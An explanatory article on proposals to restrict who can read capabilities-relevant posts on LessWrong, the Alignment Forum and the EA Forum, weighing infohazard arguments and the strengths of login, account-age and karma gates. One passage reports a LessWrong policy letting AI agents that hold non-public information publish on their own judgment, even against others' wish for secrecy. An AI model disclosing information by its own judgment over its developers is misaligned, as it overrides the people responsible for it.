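# Restricting access to capabilities-relevant posts on open forums: login, account-age and karma gates, and the case against them

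## Why restricting posts on open AI safety forums was proposed

Much of the discussion about AI safety takes place on open web forums that anyone can read. Some of the people who write there have proposed limiting who can read capabilities-relevant posts, which are posts that could help someone build more powerful AI, whatever the author intended. The forum software would enforce the limit through a gate, a rule that might admit only logged-in readers, accounts above a minimum age, users with a good enough record on the site, or people the author picks.

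The debate centres on three linked sites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum.

### Who can read and who can write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. AI has since become one of its main subjects, and LessWrong's moderators tell newcomers that AI may be the most important topic for humanity. Reading the site doesn't require an account. Creating one requires a username, an email address and a password, and LessWrong estimates that it takes less than thirty seconds. Moderators review a newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live.

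Users vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the total of the votes on everything they have written. Votes from high-karma users count for more. A user with 50 karma can moderate the discussion under their own personal blog posts, and a user with 2,000 can also moderate it under their own posts that moderators have put on the front page. Neither threshold affects who can read posts. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to email to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically open the message.

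The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a meeting place for alignment researchers. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review and promote other people's work to it. Everyone else submits posts to a queue and gets a decision within three days. Their submissions appear on LessWrong in the meantime, regardless of the decision. The two sites share accounts and a database, and the software copies every new Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Membership restricts only who can post directly. Anyone can read the forum without an invitation, though a newcomer could easily assume it was closed to non-members.

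The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, which uses software from the LessWrong team, for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Users need no karma to post, comment or vote. Some features do require it, such as adding a co-author (100 karma), mainly to hinder spammers. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* notes that people forget the forum is public and anyone can see what they post. Everything published there since December 2022 carries a Creative Commons licence that lets others copy and republish it with credit.

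### The worry, and two words for it

In a hypothetical case, a researcher wants small language models to admit when they do not know an answer. Her computing budget is tiny, so she tries giving the models their training examples in a different order, and finds that they reach the same test scores with a third less computation. Her write-up now contains a result about honesty, which interests alignment researchers, and a result about training order, which interests anyone who trains a model for any purpose. A company could adopt the new ordering and use the saved computation to train a larger and more capable system. The researcher may not notice that she has done capabilities research, which she did not set out to do.

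A commenter under *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* expressed this worry in general terms, saying that seemingly trivial breakthroughs have moved AI forward and that powerful AI now looks closer because of them. The commenter gave no examples, so the remark shows what people fear but not how often it happens. The fear has led some people to drastic conclusions. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, for example, called for a stop to publishing.

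The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" (or "infohazard") in a 2011 paper, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards*. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* gives his definition, which is roughly a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could harm someone or help someone do harm. The definition is broad enough to cover both the ending of a novel, which spoils the book for the person who hears it, and a weapon design, which may benefit the person who has it but endangers everyone else.

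*Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* argues that "infohazard" should be kept for information that harms the person who learns it, the kind a sensible person would answer with "Don't tell me that". It contrasts this with information such as a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials, which the average person might even gain from knowing but which people collectively would much rather nobody knew. People suggested "malinfo", "sociohazard" and "outfohazard" for this second kind before the author settled on "exfohazard". One commenter objected that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the wide sense Bostrom gave it, and seldom mean harm to the knower. Usage remains mixed, so readers of these forums have to work out from context which sense a writer means.

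The trick with the training examples, if it is dangerous at all, is an exfohazard. Knowing it would not harm the researcher or a colleague she told. Someone who knows a spoiler protects people by keeping quiet, but the danger of an exfohazard depends on how many people know it and who they are. An author can therefore reduce the danger by choosing the readers, and still get help from some of them.

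### A gate to let people say more

The request for gates came from a LessWrong user who thought that people on the site were already keeping too much to themselves. The user began a post on self-censorship with a kind of fable about LessWrong, without naming the site at first. In the fable, people believe that some true ideas, the ones that advance AI capabilities, are "Risky" and must not spread. They enforce this themselves, without any government ban, by rebuking anyone who voices a Risky idea and warning researchers off projects that might turn one up.

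On this account, group reasoning suffers. People can still think whatever they like in private, but they have trouble learning what others think. A speaker who comes near a Risky idea talks around it or, more often, drops the thought. The user expected errors even in subjects that seem unrelated, because facts about the world are connected and people cannot exclude one set without distorting their understanding of the rest.

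The user would not have published a design for strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, but complained that caution had spread well beyond such designs, to matters already in print. People would not mention a paper they thought made a big advance, or say what broad ingredients they thought AGI needed, because they did not want to give the idea a "signal boost" by drawing attention to something public but little noticed.

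Most of the suggested remedies needed no new software. A researcher could run an experiment and tell nobody, or only a few trusted friends. Researchers could also form groups that keep secrets, as the user believed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, had done. Outsiders could email ideas to such a group, with a working demonstration if one was needed to deter cranks. The remaining suggestion was for LessWrong to add a feature letting people limit individual posts or comments to logged-in users, and maybe set a karma threshold for readers.

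The user proposed the restriction to get people to share more, though out of context it looks like a call for more secrecy. People were saying nothing, and the user thought "a little bit of a cloak of obscurity" might make them comfortable enough to speak.

A weak gate may be enough for that purpose. When a paper is already public, readers shut out of the discussion can still find the paper, so the gate only has to keep the discussion from drawing attention to it. A login prompt might do that, yet do nothing to keep an unpublished training trick from a company that wanted it. The benefit also depends on what the author would have done without the gate. A restricted post adds to the discussion if she would otherwise have kept silent, but if she would have posted openly, the restriction only reduces her readership.

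The factual claim behind the proposal is harder to assess. The user relied on an impression of LessWrong, gave no count of withheld posts, and named no specific case. A count would be difficult because people who decide not to write something rarely say so.

### What a LessWrong administrator would remove

In 2020 a user asked Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, whether he should delete a post criticising how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had responded to the coronavirus. The user worried that the post might weaken trust in the agency when people needed to follow its advice. Pace declined to delete it and published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*.

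Pace would take down some posts. If someone posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill one per cent or more of the world's population, for example, he would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk with them, and connect them with people who had thought about such dangers. If the author seemed indifferent to the damage, he would remove the post permanently. He accepted that he could not stop such a person from publishing elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks well in search engines and he did not want the design to be easy to find. People who call for gates similarly reason that making information harder to find can be worthwhile even when nobody can keep it secret.

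Pace knew of only two kinds of information that people working on catastrophic biological risk agreed on suppressing: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries could currently attack. He thought criticism of a public agency was very different and should be allowed, because readers deciding that week whether to go to the shops needed to know how far to trust official advice, and because institutions change most readily during a crisis. He compared the case with GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose early criticism could have cost some life-saving charities their funding but, in his judgement, led to far more lives saved.

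The general reason behind these was that people who silence a true statement because its consequences look bad are trusting their own forecast, and Pace thought the truth surprises people too often to justify that trust. He followed Bostrom in allowing an exception for information that might lead to an existential catastrophe, one that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He also quoted Bostrom's warning that convenient exceptions can weaken fragile norms of truthfulness.

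Pace's post shows how hard it is to decide in practice what to remove. He first gave articles on how to escape a mass quarantine as another example of what he might remove, then added a note that he was no longer sure, because people who give such advice often do so out of distrust of the government. He also used "infohazard" more loosely than Bostrom, applying it to a misleading argument with a false conclusion, whereas Bostrom's definition covers only true information. The case is also a less clear test than it seems, because a critic of the CDC post replied that its problem was factual errors and unreasonable criticisms, which is a complaint about quality.

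Pace made an exception for AI capabilities in his defence of open discussion. He wrote that, for AI capabilities and bioweapons, the LessWrong engineering team had given more thought to features for "multi-stage publication", in which an idea could go to a small circle before the public. He had also spent a good while considering how to redesign the site so that people could discuss and vet such ideas privately. His defence therefore does not settle how to handle a capabilities-relevant post. Many LessWrong users believe that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on that view some posts would fall under his exception. But a workable pathogen design could enable someone to kill large numbers of people, while a cheaper way to train a model is usually one small contribution among many, so it is not obvious that the same rule should cover both.

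### The forums' rules in 2026

LessWrong still has no up-to-date statement of moderation policy for the whole site. Its moderators describe their method as case law, in which they decide each situation as it arises, based on an overall assessment, and write up their reasoning. Pace's post is therefore best read as a precedent from one administrator about one kind of case.

The EA Forum has a short written rule. Lizka lists "Information hazards that concern us" among the content that moderators discourage and may delete or edit, and lets them decide which hazards qualify. The moderators also say they try to moderate lightly and would rather see an idea presented imperfectly than not see it at all. The Alignment Forum vets for quality. Its rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome, and the invented training trick would easily meet that standard.

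Newer rules on AI-generated text mostly concern who wrote a post. On the EA Forum, Lizka's guide now requires authors to disclose at the top of a post if more than a tenth of the final version is AI-generated. In 2026, LessWrong began requiring authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks, and its software rejects posts that score too high on an automatic detector.

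One part of LessWrong's policy does deal with secrecy, and it leans towards disclosure. LessWrong's first rules on AI writing, set out in 2025, included a section on AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. An agent may normally post only with a human collaborator who puts real work into the text and vouches for it. The moderators made an exception for an agent that has information not widely known and a thought-through belief that publishing it will substantially improve the chances of a good future for humanity. Such an agent may post alone, even if someone would prefer the information to stay secret. The 2026 update left this section unchanged.

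The moderators expect the exception to fit best where the agent is the only copy of its kind, is at or beyond what most experts consider the frontier of capabilities, and is unknown to the public. One commenter doubted that such agents would see the invitation, since developers might block them from pages that encourage whistleblowing. An agent that did see it would have to judge, much as a human author with a capabilities-relevant post does, whether the world is better off if everyone can read the information. The policy directs an unsure agent to a moderator but does not mention publishing to a limited set of readers.

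## Judging whether a post would advance AI capabilities

Before choosing a restriction, an author has to judge whether the post would help anyone build more powerful AI. People who have argued about this on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep coming back to the same questions:

- Is the idea new?
- Has anyone tested it?
- Who could use it?
- What would happen if the author published nothing? (the counterfactual effect)
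- Would publication help alignment more than it helps capabilities? (the differential effect)
- If the idea is already public, would the post be a signal boost?

The researcher who found a cheaper way to train small language models while trying to make them honest could ask each of these questions about her own draft.

### The questions applied to one result

Someone judging a post would start by looking for its idea in published papers. A search can show that an idea is old but not that it is new, because the large AI companies keep much of their work secret. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan has pointed out that people who neither work at such a company nor follow the latest literature tend to overestimate how novel their insights are. Another LessWrong user described constantly thinking of ways to improve neural networks while learning about them. Most of the ideas either failed when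 the user tried them or had already occurred to someone else. The user argued that someone too cautious to try such ideas would understand AI less well and fear its arrival more, without delaying it at all.

The researcher has run an experiment, so her idea has more support than most. But she tested it only on small models, and the saving may vanish in much larger ones. Her post would give a company a reason to try the trick, but the company would still have to pay for a test to find out whether it worked.

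In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, the LessWrong user MadHatter (2023) argued that nothing can be all that dangerous if everyone knows how it works. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, responded by raising the question of who gains an ability. He asked MadHatter to imagine someone with school biology, $10,000, six months and a community college laboratory who wants to make a measles strain that resists the vaccine. Byrnes put that person's existing chance of success at roughly zero, and asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that raised it to 90 per cent.

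A trick that saves a third of the cost of training matters most to companies that already spend heavily on it. A student with one graphics card gains little that could endanger anyone. A pathogen recipe raises a different worry about readers, because it empowers the many people who have few resources.

Byrnes also wanted MadHatter to say what would happen if the researcher published and if she didn't. If several other groups are about to announce the same trick, her silence delays it by perhaps a few weeks. Her post would then do little good either, since alignment researchers would soon read about the trick elsewhere. MadHatter suggested borrowing a convention from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker and wait 90 days before publishing. Byrnes answered that health agencies have worked on pandemic defence for decades and would not finish in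 90 days. A waiting period makes sense when someone can fix the flaw before the period ends, but nobody can release a fix for a technique that makes training cheaper.

To judge the differential effect, she can weigh her two results separately. The finding about honesty may be worth publishing even if the finding about training order isn't, and she may be able to describe one without the other. The comparison can mislead, though. One commenter imagined an alignment method that adds nothing to capabilities and solves much of the problem, but companies mistake it for a complete solution. Publishing it might encourage them to press ahead. Another commenter replied that the author could describe the method's flaws in the same post, and that some companies would press ahead with or without such a method.

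She may also discover that the trick appears in an old paper that hardly anyone has read. Whether her post would then change anything depends partly on who she is. Byrnes observed that random people announce the next great change in AI methods all the time and nobody listens, even if one of them is right. The same claim might matter if a leader of the field made it in a conference keynote, or if it came with code that others could run immediately.

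### Leake's case for keeping nearly everything private

Much of the work of judging posts would be unnecessary if publishing almost any idea about AI did more harm than good. Leake (2024) came close to saying this in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake is head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

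She argued that building a superintelligence that does what people intend is considerably harder than building any superintelligence at all, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. She thought very little research helps only alignment, because a few changes can turn any alignment design into a dangerous one. She considered work that makes AI more understandable or more helpful even worse, since it helps whoever uses it, and most of those people are working on capabilities. She also suggested, more speculatively, that if people who choose alignment tend to reason better, they need other people's ideas less, so a published idea helps people working on capabilities more.

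Leake concluded that only alignment researchers who trust one another should share ideas about AI. If authors had no private channel, she advised them to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI if they found that too hard. She wanted LessWrong to focus on teaching people to reason well enough to see that building superintelligence is a bad idea.

She answered authors who say that an idea is already out there by arguing that publicity comes in degrees. If a ship has 85 per cent sailed, she said, nobody should push it to 87. Few people focus on the ideas that would help them most, so a reminder can do harm even when it contains nothing new. This is the strongest part of her case, and it doesn't depend on her wider pessimism. An author who thinks that companies have overlooked a published method has a reason to avoid praising it.

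She told authors who expect their impact to be small that only its direction matters. Humanity's chance of survival depends on many small contributions, so even a slightly harmful one is wrong. However, authors seldom know the direction. A large effect on capabilities may be obvious, but when a post's benefits and harms are both slight, an author can easily misjudge which is greater. The rule therefore gives little help with ordinary posts, which are the majority.

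In the comments, Leake described a more modest aim of getting people to weigh whether to publish, because she thought that many published by default and overestimated the good it did. She was also willing to have some work published, chiefly research on what goals to give an AI rather than how to make it adopt them. Her examples included decision theory and corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it). Much of that work is close to Orthogonal's own field. One commenter doubted that even this was safe, saying that merely discussing agency in connection with AI advances capabilities.

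### Are ideas what capabilities researchers lack?

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who shared some of Leake's caution, thought she greatly underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities. Most AI papers make no real progress, he said, so ideas that would advance the field are rare. Anyone who has one must then persuade people who are busy promoting their own plans and have learned to ignore suggestions that lack strong experimental evidence or a respected backer. Gao thought knowing which ideas are correct was more valuable than having new ones, because the field already has more ideas than it can use. He did not apply this argument to alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities, which he thought they shouldn't do.

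Chan agreed with Gao's points and cited the history of the field. Some very successful techniques work for different reasons than their inventors gave. Other brilliant ideas failed, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters. A newcomer who reads only about the successes, often with explanations added afterwards, will overestimate how much insight matters.

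Chan made an exception that closely fits the researcher's trick. He thought that someone who finds a cheap way to improve training, and confirms it with small or medium-sized experiments, should reconsider publishing. Chan thought people rarely do this by accident, since they should realize they are doing capabilities research when they test whether an idea improves performance. The invented researcher would not have realized this in the same way, because she was measuring honesty when she noticed the saving.

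Chan also asked Leake for evidence. As far as he could tell, alignment work had produced very few capabilities insights, possibly none. He suggested that if Leake knew of examples too dangerous to name, a trusted third party could confirm that they existed. Another commenter said that some things should never have been published, and that listing them would defeat the purpose. That position is consistent with a fear of drawing attention to dangerous posts, but it prevents others from checking the claim. It also makes the lack of public examples weaker evidence for Chan's side than it would be in most disputes.

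### Ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher

A commenter whom another user addressed as Ryan tried to quantify the tradeoff between accidentally helping capabilities research and slowing safety research by not publishing. More than ten times as many people seemed to be working directly on capabilities as on safety. If both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10 per cent, so the accidental help from safety research should be smaller than that. The commenter compared this with a case in which safety researchers stop publishing and their work slows by 50 per cent.

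A simple example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and safety researchers, at their present pace, need ten years to prepare for it. If their publications speed up capabilities by the full 10 per cent, dangerous AI arrives after about nine years and the researchers are ready about a year too late. If they stop publishing, dangerous AI still arrives after ten years, but their preparations take twenty and finish ten years too late. With these figures, not publishing would be better only if it slowed safety research by less than about 8 per cent.

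The halving is the weak point, because Ryan only supposed it. Nobody in the thread had measured how much a lack of publication would slow safety research, and the effect would depend on how much researchers could still share privately. The 10 per cent limit is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that a safety researcher helps capabilities no more than a capabilities researcher does.

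Even a sound average is weak evidence about a particular post. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), noted that most findings have hardly any effect and a few have enormous ones. They warned that an author who publishes five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one. Ryan's argument therefore supports openness as a default, but an author with an unusual result still has to judge it separately.

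### The dispute over RLHF

One of Ryan's critics cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to show that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping that it would lead to more ambitious ways of aligning AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in November 2022.

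In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still thought his work on RLHF had been worth doing. He argued that researchers can't study how a basic method fails until someone has built it, and that the more advanced methods he favoured use many of the same parts. He expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway as its commercial value grew, and companies also had substitutes, such as training a model to imitate good answers. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

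Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because the only other capabilities-focused company to set up its own RLHF system in the meantime was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

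Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for many more people to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He thought training on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect.

The evidence Christiano and Habryka argued over was inconclusive. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on examples of good answers, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the successor was better, but only modestly. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also differ in their training data. Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that soon became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without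 RLHF, he argued, then the substitutes for RLHF did not give a company a product it could sell. But he was relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Their estimates turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano found that plausible, and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka thought this money would do three to five times as much harm per dollar as other AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. All of these figures are guesses, and most concern the whole ChatGPT release, which involved more than RLHF.

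Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, has effects of its own, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but it also limits his defence, because the more certain it is that companies would soon have built RLHF, the less credit he can take for what alignment researchers learned from his early work.

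RLHF weakens the assumption behind Ryan's 10 per cent, because a small group motivated by safety may have removed an obstacle that much larger groups had left alone. Ryan rejected the example. He thought it plausible that people worried about AI had considerably hastened its development, but by working directly on capabilities. The case is reassuring for forum authors in one respect, because although Christiano first posted about the approach in 2015, it did not transform anyone's products until teams inside OpenAI had spent years building and testing it.

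### How researchers and laboratories decide what to publish

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to release a result, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Nate Soares, then its executive director, cited the danger of advancing capabilities, but also said that researchers had been flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed groups. Two years later MIRI said that progress on this research had been slow. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with it, but outsiders can't tell because they have never seen most of the work.

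Interpretability researchers took up the question in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally, and the worry is that people who understand a system better can also improve it. H3, a new language model design, was one cause of the debate. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, some AI safety researchers on Twitter feared that interpretability had produced a capabilities advance, and the discussion led Hobbhahn and Chan to write their post. The commenter thought H3 itself shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

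Hobbhahn and Chan distinguished three ways in which interpretability research could help capabilities. First, a finding might improve models directly, though they knew of no case. Second, it might give someone else an idea. The researchers behind two capabilities papers confirmed that a core motivation had been Anthropic's work on "induction heads", which are parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. Third, interpretability tools might let engineers see sooner whether a change had worked. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the field had helped capabilities so little because it wasn't yet good enough to help anyone, and that its value to alignment and to capabilities would grow together.

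There are now some signs of that growth. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another in a language model, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study was informal and relied a good deal on intuition and trial and error, so it only partly resembles the research that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind.

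Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first. Findings that add to earlier ones, such as another example of a known type of circuit, carry little risk, but a basic insight into how networks store information could carry a lot. The researchers they consulted disagreed. Stephen Casper said that people should often avoid research that is too risky to publish, rather than do it in secret. Neel Nanda agreed that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, and thought that newcomers worried far too much. Soares, also writing in 2023, supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to close it off if it began to yield insights that could significantly advance capabilities. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw no need for a special rule, arguing that authors should hold back a result if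 they strongly suspect it advances capabilities, whatever field it comes from.

Beren Millidge, who had worked at the AI company Conjecture, wanted a strict test before anyone called an idea too dangerous to share. The test would require strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that it works in real systems at scale. The idea would also have to be new to the field and have no value for safety.

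Byrnes thought the test might suit Millidge's former workplace but would miss some of the most dangerous ideas. He compared current AI to aeroplanes and a future kind of AI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. Early rocket parts would not improve any aeroplane, and they might do nothing impressive until someone had all of them. So he worried more about obscure theories of how the brain works than about small gains in existing models.

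His own advice was that an author can sit on an idea and work on something else, even if the idea has some value for safety, when capabilities researchers will probably find and publish it before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the author has also avoided wasting time on it. This suits a researcher with plenty of other projects better than a newcomer, who needs published work to show what they can do.

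The large AI companies hold back much more, and have commercial reasons to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, but it continued to publish on safety and interpretability. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Others have been more open. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 along with an account of its training.

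This secrecy makes it harder for a forum author to judge a post's effect. A leading company may already use the researcher's trick and learn nothing from her post, but the post might help its competitors catch up. An author who considers only the most advanced laboratory could therefore call an idea harmless when it would be new to the five or ten companies behind that laboratory.

### Whether automated research changes the answer

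Gao and Chan wrote in 2024, when testing an idea took a skilled person's time. AI agents can now write the code for many experiments and run them, so a company may be able to test an idea for much less money.

If testing does become cheap, untested ideas should become more useful to capabilities researchers, though this is an inference. Gao argued that readers ignore such ideas because they can't try them all. A company whose agents can run experiments cheaply could try many more, and the agents wouldn't need good judgement if a person or a forum post had already supplied the question. Specific ideas with a clear measure of success would be affected most. Chan remarked that a capabilities researcher can make a change and see whether the model's prediction error falls, while many alignment ideas have no such test. Cheap experiments would then help capabilities more than alignment, and publishing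 a specific training idea would favour capabilities more than it does now.

Something similar may already be happening in mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, before the original project has time to develop. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. His concern was for the health of mathematics, not dangerous AI, but he was describing readers who act on a bare suggestion, which Gao thought capabilities researchers seldom do.

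Automation can also make a post matter less. A company whose agents can generate ideas as well as test them is more likely to find the researcher's trick without her. If it can test everything in the published literature, drawing attention to a particular paper helps it less. And large training runs remain expensive however little the engineering costs, so someone still has to choose which small-scale successes deserve a full trial. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. For now, an author probably has less reason than in 2024 to assume that readers will ignore a specific, easily checked training idea because it is untested. A vague or general idea is about as safe to post as before.

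## Login, account-age and karma gates: what each one stops

Suppose the researcher with the cheaper training method decides to restrict who can read her post. The gates she could ask for differ mainly in how much a stranger must do to get through. None of them checks whether a reader wants to build more powerful AI, so each one stops such readers only by accident, along with some people whose help she wants.

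### What the software can enforce

LessWrong and the EA Forum run on the same open-source code, ForumMagnum. According to LessWrong's *Forum Magnum*, the team wrote it in 2017 to replace a version of Reddit's code that had become hard to maintain. When someone opens a post, their browser requests the text from the forum's server and displays it.

A gate has to act at the first of these steps, when the server decides whether to send the text. If the server sends it to everyone and the browser hides it, anyone who knows how to inspect a web page can read it. In *Private content in public post?*, a new administrator of a site on Discourse, another forum program, wanted part of a post to appear only to logged-in users. One person offered an add-on that hid posts in the browser, but admitted that an experienced developer could easily get the text anyway.

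ForumMagnum needs the stronger kind of gate because programs other than browsers also request posts from its server. *lesspub_schema*, code written by an outside developer, requests whole series of LessWrong posts with their full text, titles and authors. A restriction only on the web page would not affect it.

It isn't clear whether the forums offer such a gate. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* listed login-only posts among the features that someone would have to write for ForumMagnum. When a user proposed something similar on the EA Forum, a person who seemed to be on its team replied that they had considered the feature for a while but hadn't decided. ForumMagnum may have such a setting now. An author can check the post editor's options menu or ask a moderator. If an option refers to "established" accounts, she will also need to ask what that means, because it could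 mean old, well regarded by other users, or approved by a moderator, and each would let in different people.

### Login

With a login gate, the server sends the post only to people who have signed in. A stranger gets through by creating an account, which takes less than half a minute on LessWrong.

Having to register is enough to turn away many casual visitors. Some of them would have been useful, such as a statistician who has worked on the order of training examples for years and gets a link from a colleague. She may not want another account, or may not want to give an unfamiliar website her email address. LessWrong also advises newcomers to read for a while before they join discussions or write posts, but the gate would make them register before they knew whether the site interested them.

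A login gate also keeps out search engines and most crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, because they don't sign in. *Keeping content out of LLM training datasets* notes that a login requirement relies on automated visitors being unwilling or unable to create accounts. This was a safer assumption before AI agents could fill in web forms. Even without an agent, someone who wanted the posts on one forum could register by hand and let a program use the account. A login gate therefore works best against crawlers that copy pages from across the whole web, whose operators have no special interest in LessWrong.

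A login may be enough for a post about a little-noticed public paper, where the poster only wants to avoid drawing more attention to it. It does little to protect an unpublished training trick, because any engineer can sign up in thirty seconds, and it also shuts out a statistician who doesn't have an account.

### Minimum account age

An age gate makes new accounts wait before they can read the post. The operator sets a minimum account age, say 90 days, and the server blocks younger accounts.

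If the software for a 90-day account-age gate checks an account's age when its owner tries to read the post, a stranger who registers today can read it in 90 days. If it instead compares the registration date with the post's date, that stranger can never read it unless the author lifts the restriction. The second version is much harsher on people who have just entered the field. Under either version, a specialist whom the author invites to comment would have to wait or get a copy some other way.

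The wait is most useful when a post suddenly attracts outside attention. If someone shares it on social media, hundreds of people may follow the link, and most will lose interest before their accounts are old enough. But accounts age without any effort from their owners. Someone who registered in 2019 and never wrote anything would pass at once, and a person who expects to want access next year can register now.

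The protection from a waiting period also depends on how soon others would find the idea. A 90-day wait keeps new accounts out for as long as secrecy matters if three groups are about to announce the same training trick, but it makes almost no difference if nobody else would find the trick for five years.

### Minimum karma

A karma gate admits users whose karma is above a threshold. The forums already use such thresholds to restrict some actions. For instance, a user needs 100 karma to post the same text to LessWrong and the EA Forum at once. A reading gate would apply a threshold to viewing posts.

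To pass a karma gate, a new reader has to write things that other users like. On the EA Forum, an ordinary upvote on a comment means the voter appreciates it and thinks more people should see it. Users can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, but those votes don't count towards karma. Karma therefore measures approval, which a person may earn by being funny, explaining things clearly or writing about popular subjects, and none of this shows whether they can keep a secret.

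Karma gates may favour people who are less likely to keep dangerous findings private. Suppose two researchers discover the same training trick. One publishes it in an exciting post and gains 200 karma. The other decides it is dangerous and tells nobody, so her karma doesn't change. A gate set at 100 would admit the first and exclude the second, although the second has just shown the discretion the gate is meant to select for.

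The score also grows with time, because it is a total. For example, a user who wrote 300 comments over five years, each with a net gain of two points, would have 600 karma, while a physicist who joined last month and wrote one excellent post might have 80. Someone who has read the forum for a decade without writing anything has next to none. Established users' votes also carry more weight, so a newcomer gains karma fastest by pleasing people who already have high scores.

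Limiting how much new users can post can slow their accumulation of karma. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a member of the LessWrong team proposed that new users be limited by default to one comment a day and one post a week, with more freedom for those whose contributions other users upvoted. The proposal was at an early stage, and the team member thought colleagues might prefer something else. Under a fixed limit of one comment a day, a newcomer who gained three karma from every comment and wrote no posts would need about five weeks to reach 100.

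This makes a karma gate harder to pass than an age gate. Anyone can register a hundred accounts and leave them to age, but earning a good score on each would take work, and the EA Forum's moderators look for people who use several accounts to deceive others. The gate would keep out crawlers, idle accounts and most people who came for a single post. It would also keep out the statistician, who has all the expertise the researcher needs but has no reason to spend five weeks commenting on a forum first.

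### Alignment Forum membership

In an earlier thread asking for a way to choose each post's readers, Leake wondered whether the right to post on the Alignment Forum might be a reasonable sign that a person could be trusted. A gate based on this idea would show a post only to the forum's members. It would be by far the narrowest of the general rules, because the forum has few members. The operator would also have to stop the software from copying the post to LessWrong.

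A new reader would need to produce alignment research that impressed the people who run the forum. This is better evidence of good intentions than a karma score, since few people would do months of alignment work to read one restricted post. Members also have reputations among colleagues that they could damage by passing a secret on. Still, the people who run the forum chose members for the quality of their research, without asking how they handle confidential material or what they owe their employers.

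The rule would exclude most people who work on AI safety, including students, independent researchers, and engineers who could repeat the experiment but have never written about alignment. The researcher's finding about honesty in small models might interest these people in particular, because they can work with small models on a small budget. If she wants a few experts to check the result, she probably knows which ones, and her own list of names would suit her better than a membership list someone else drew up for another purpose.

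### Noindex and unlisted links

Two weaker measures make a post harder to find without checking who opens it.

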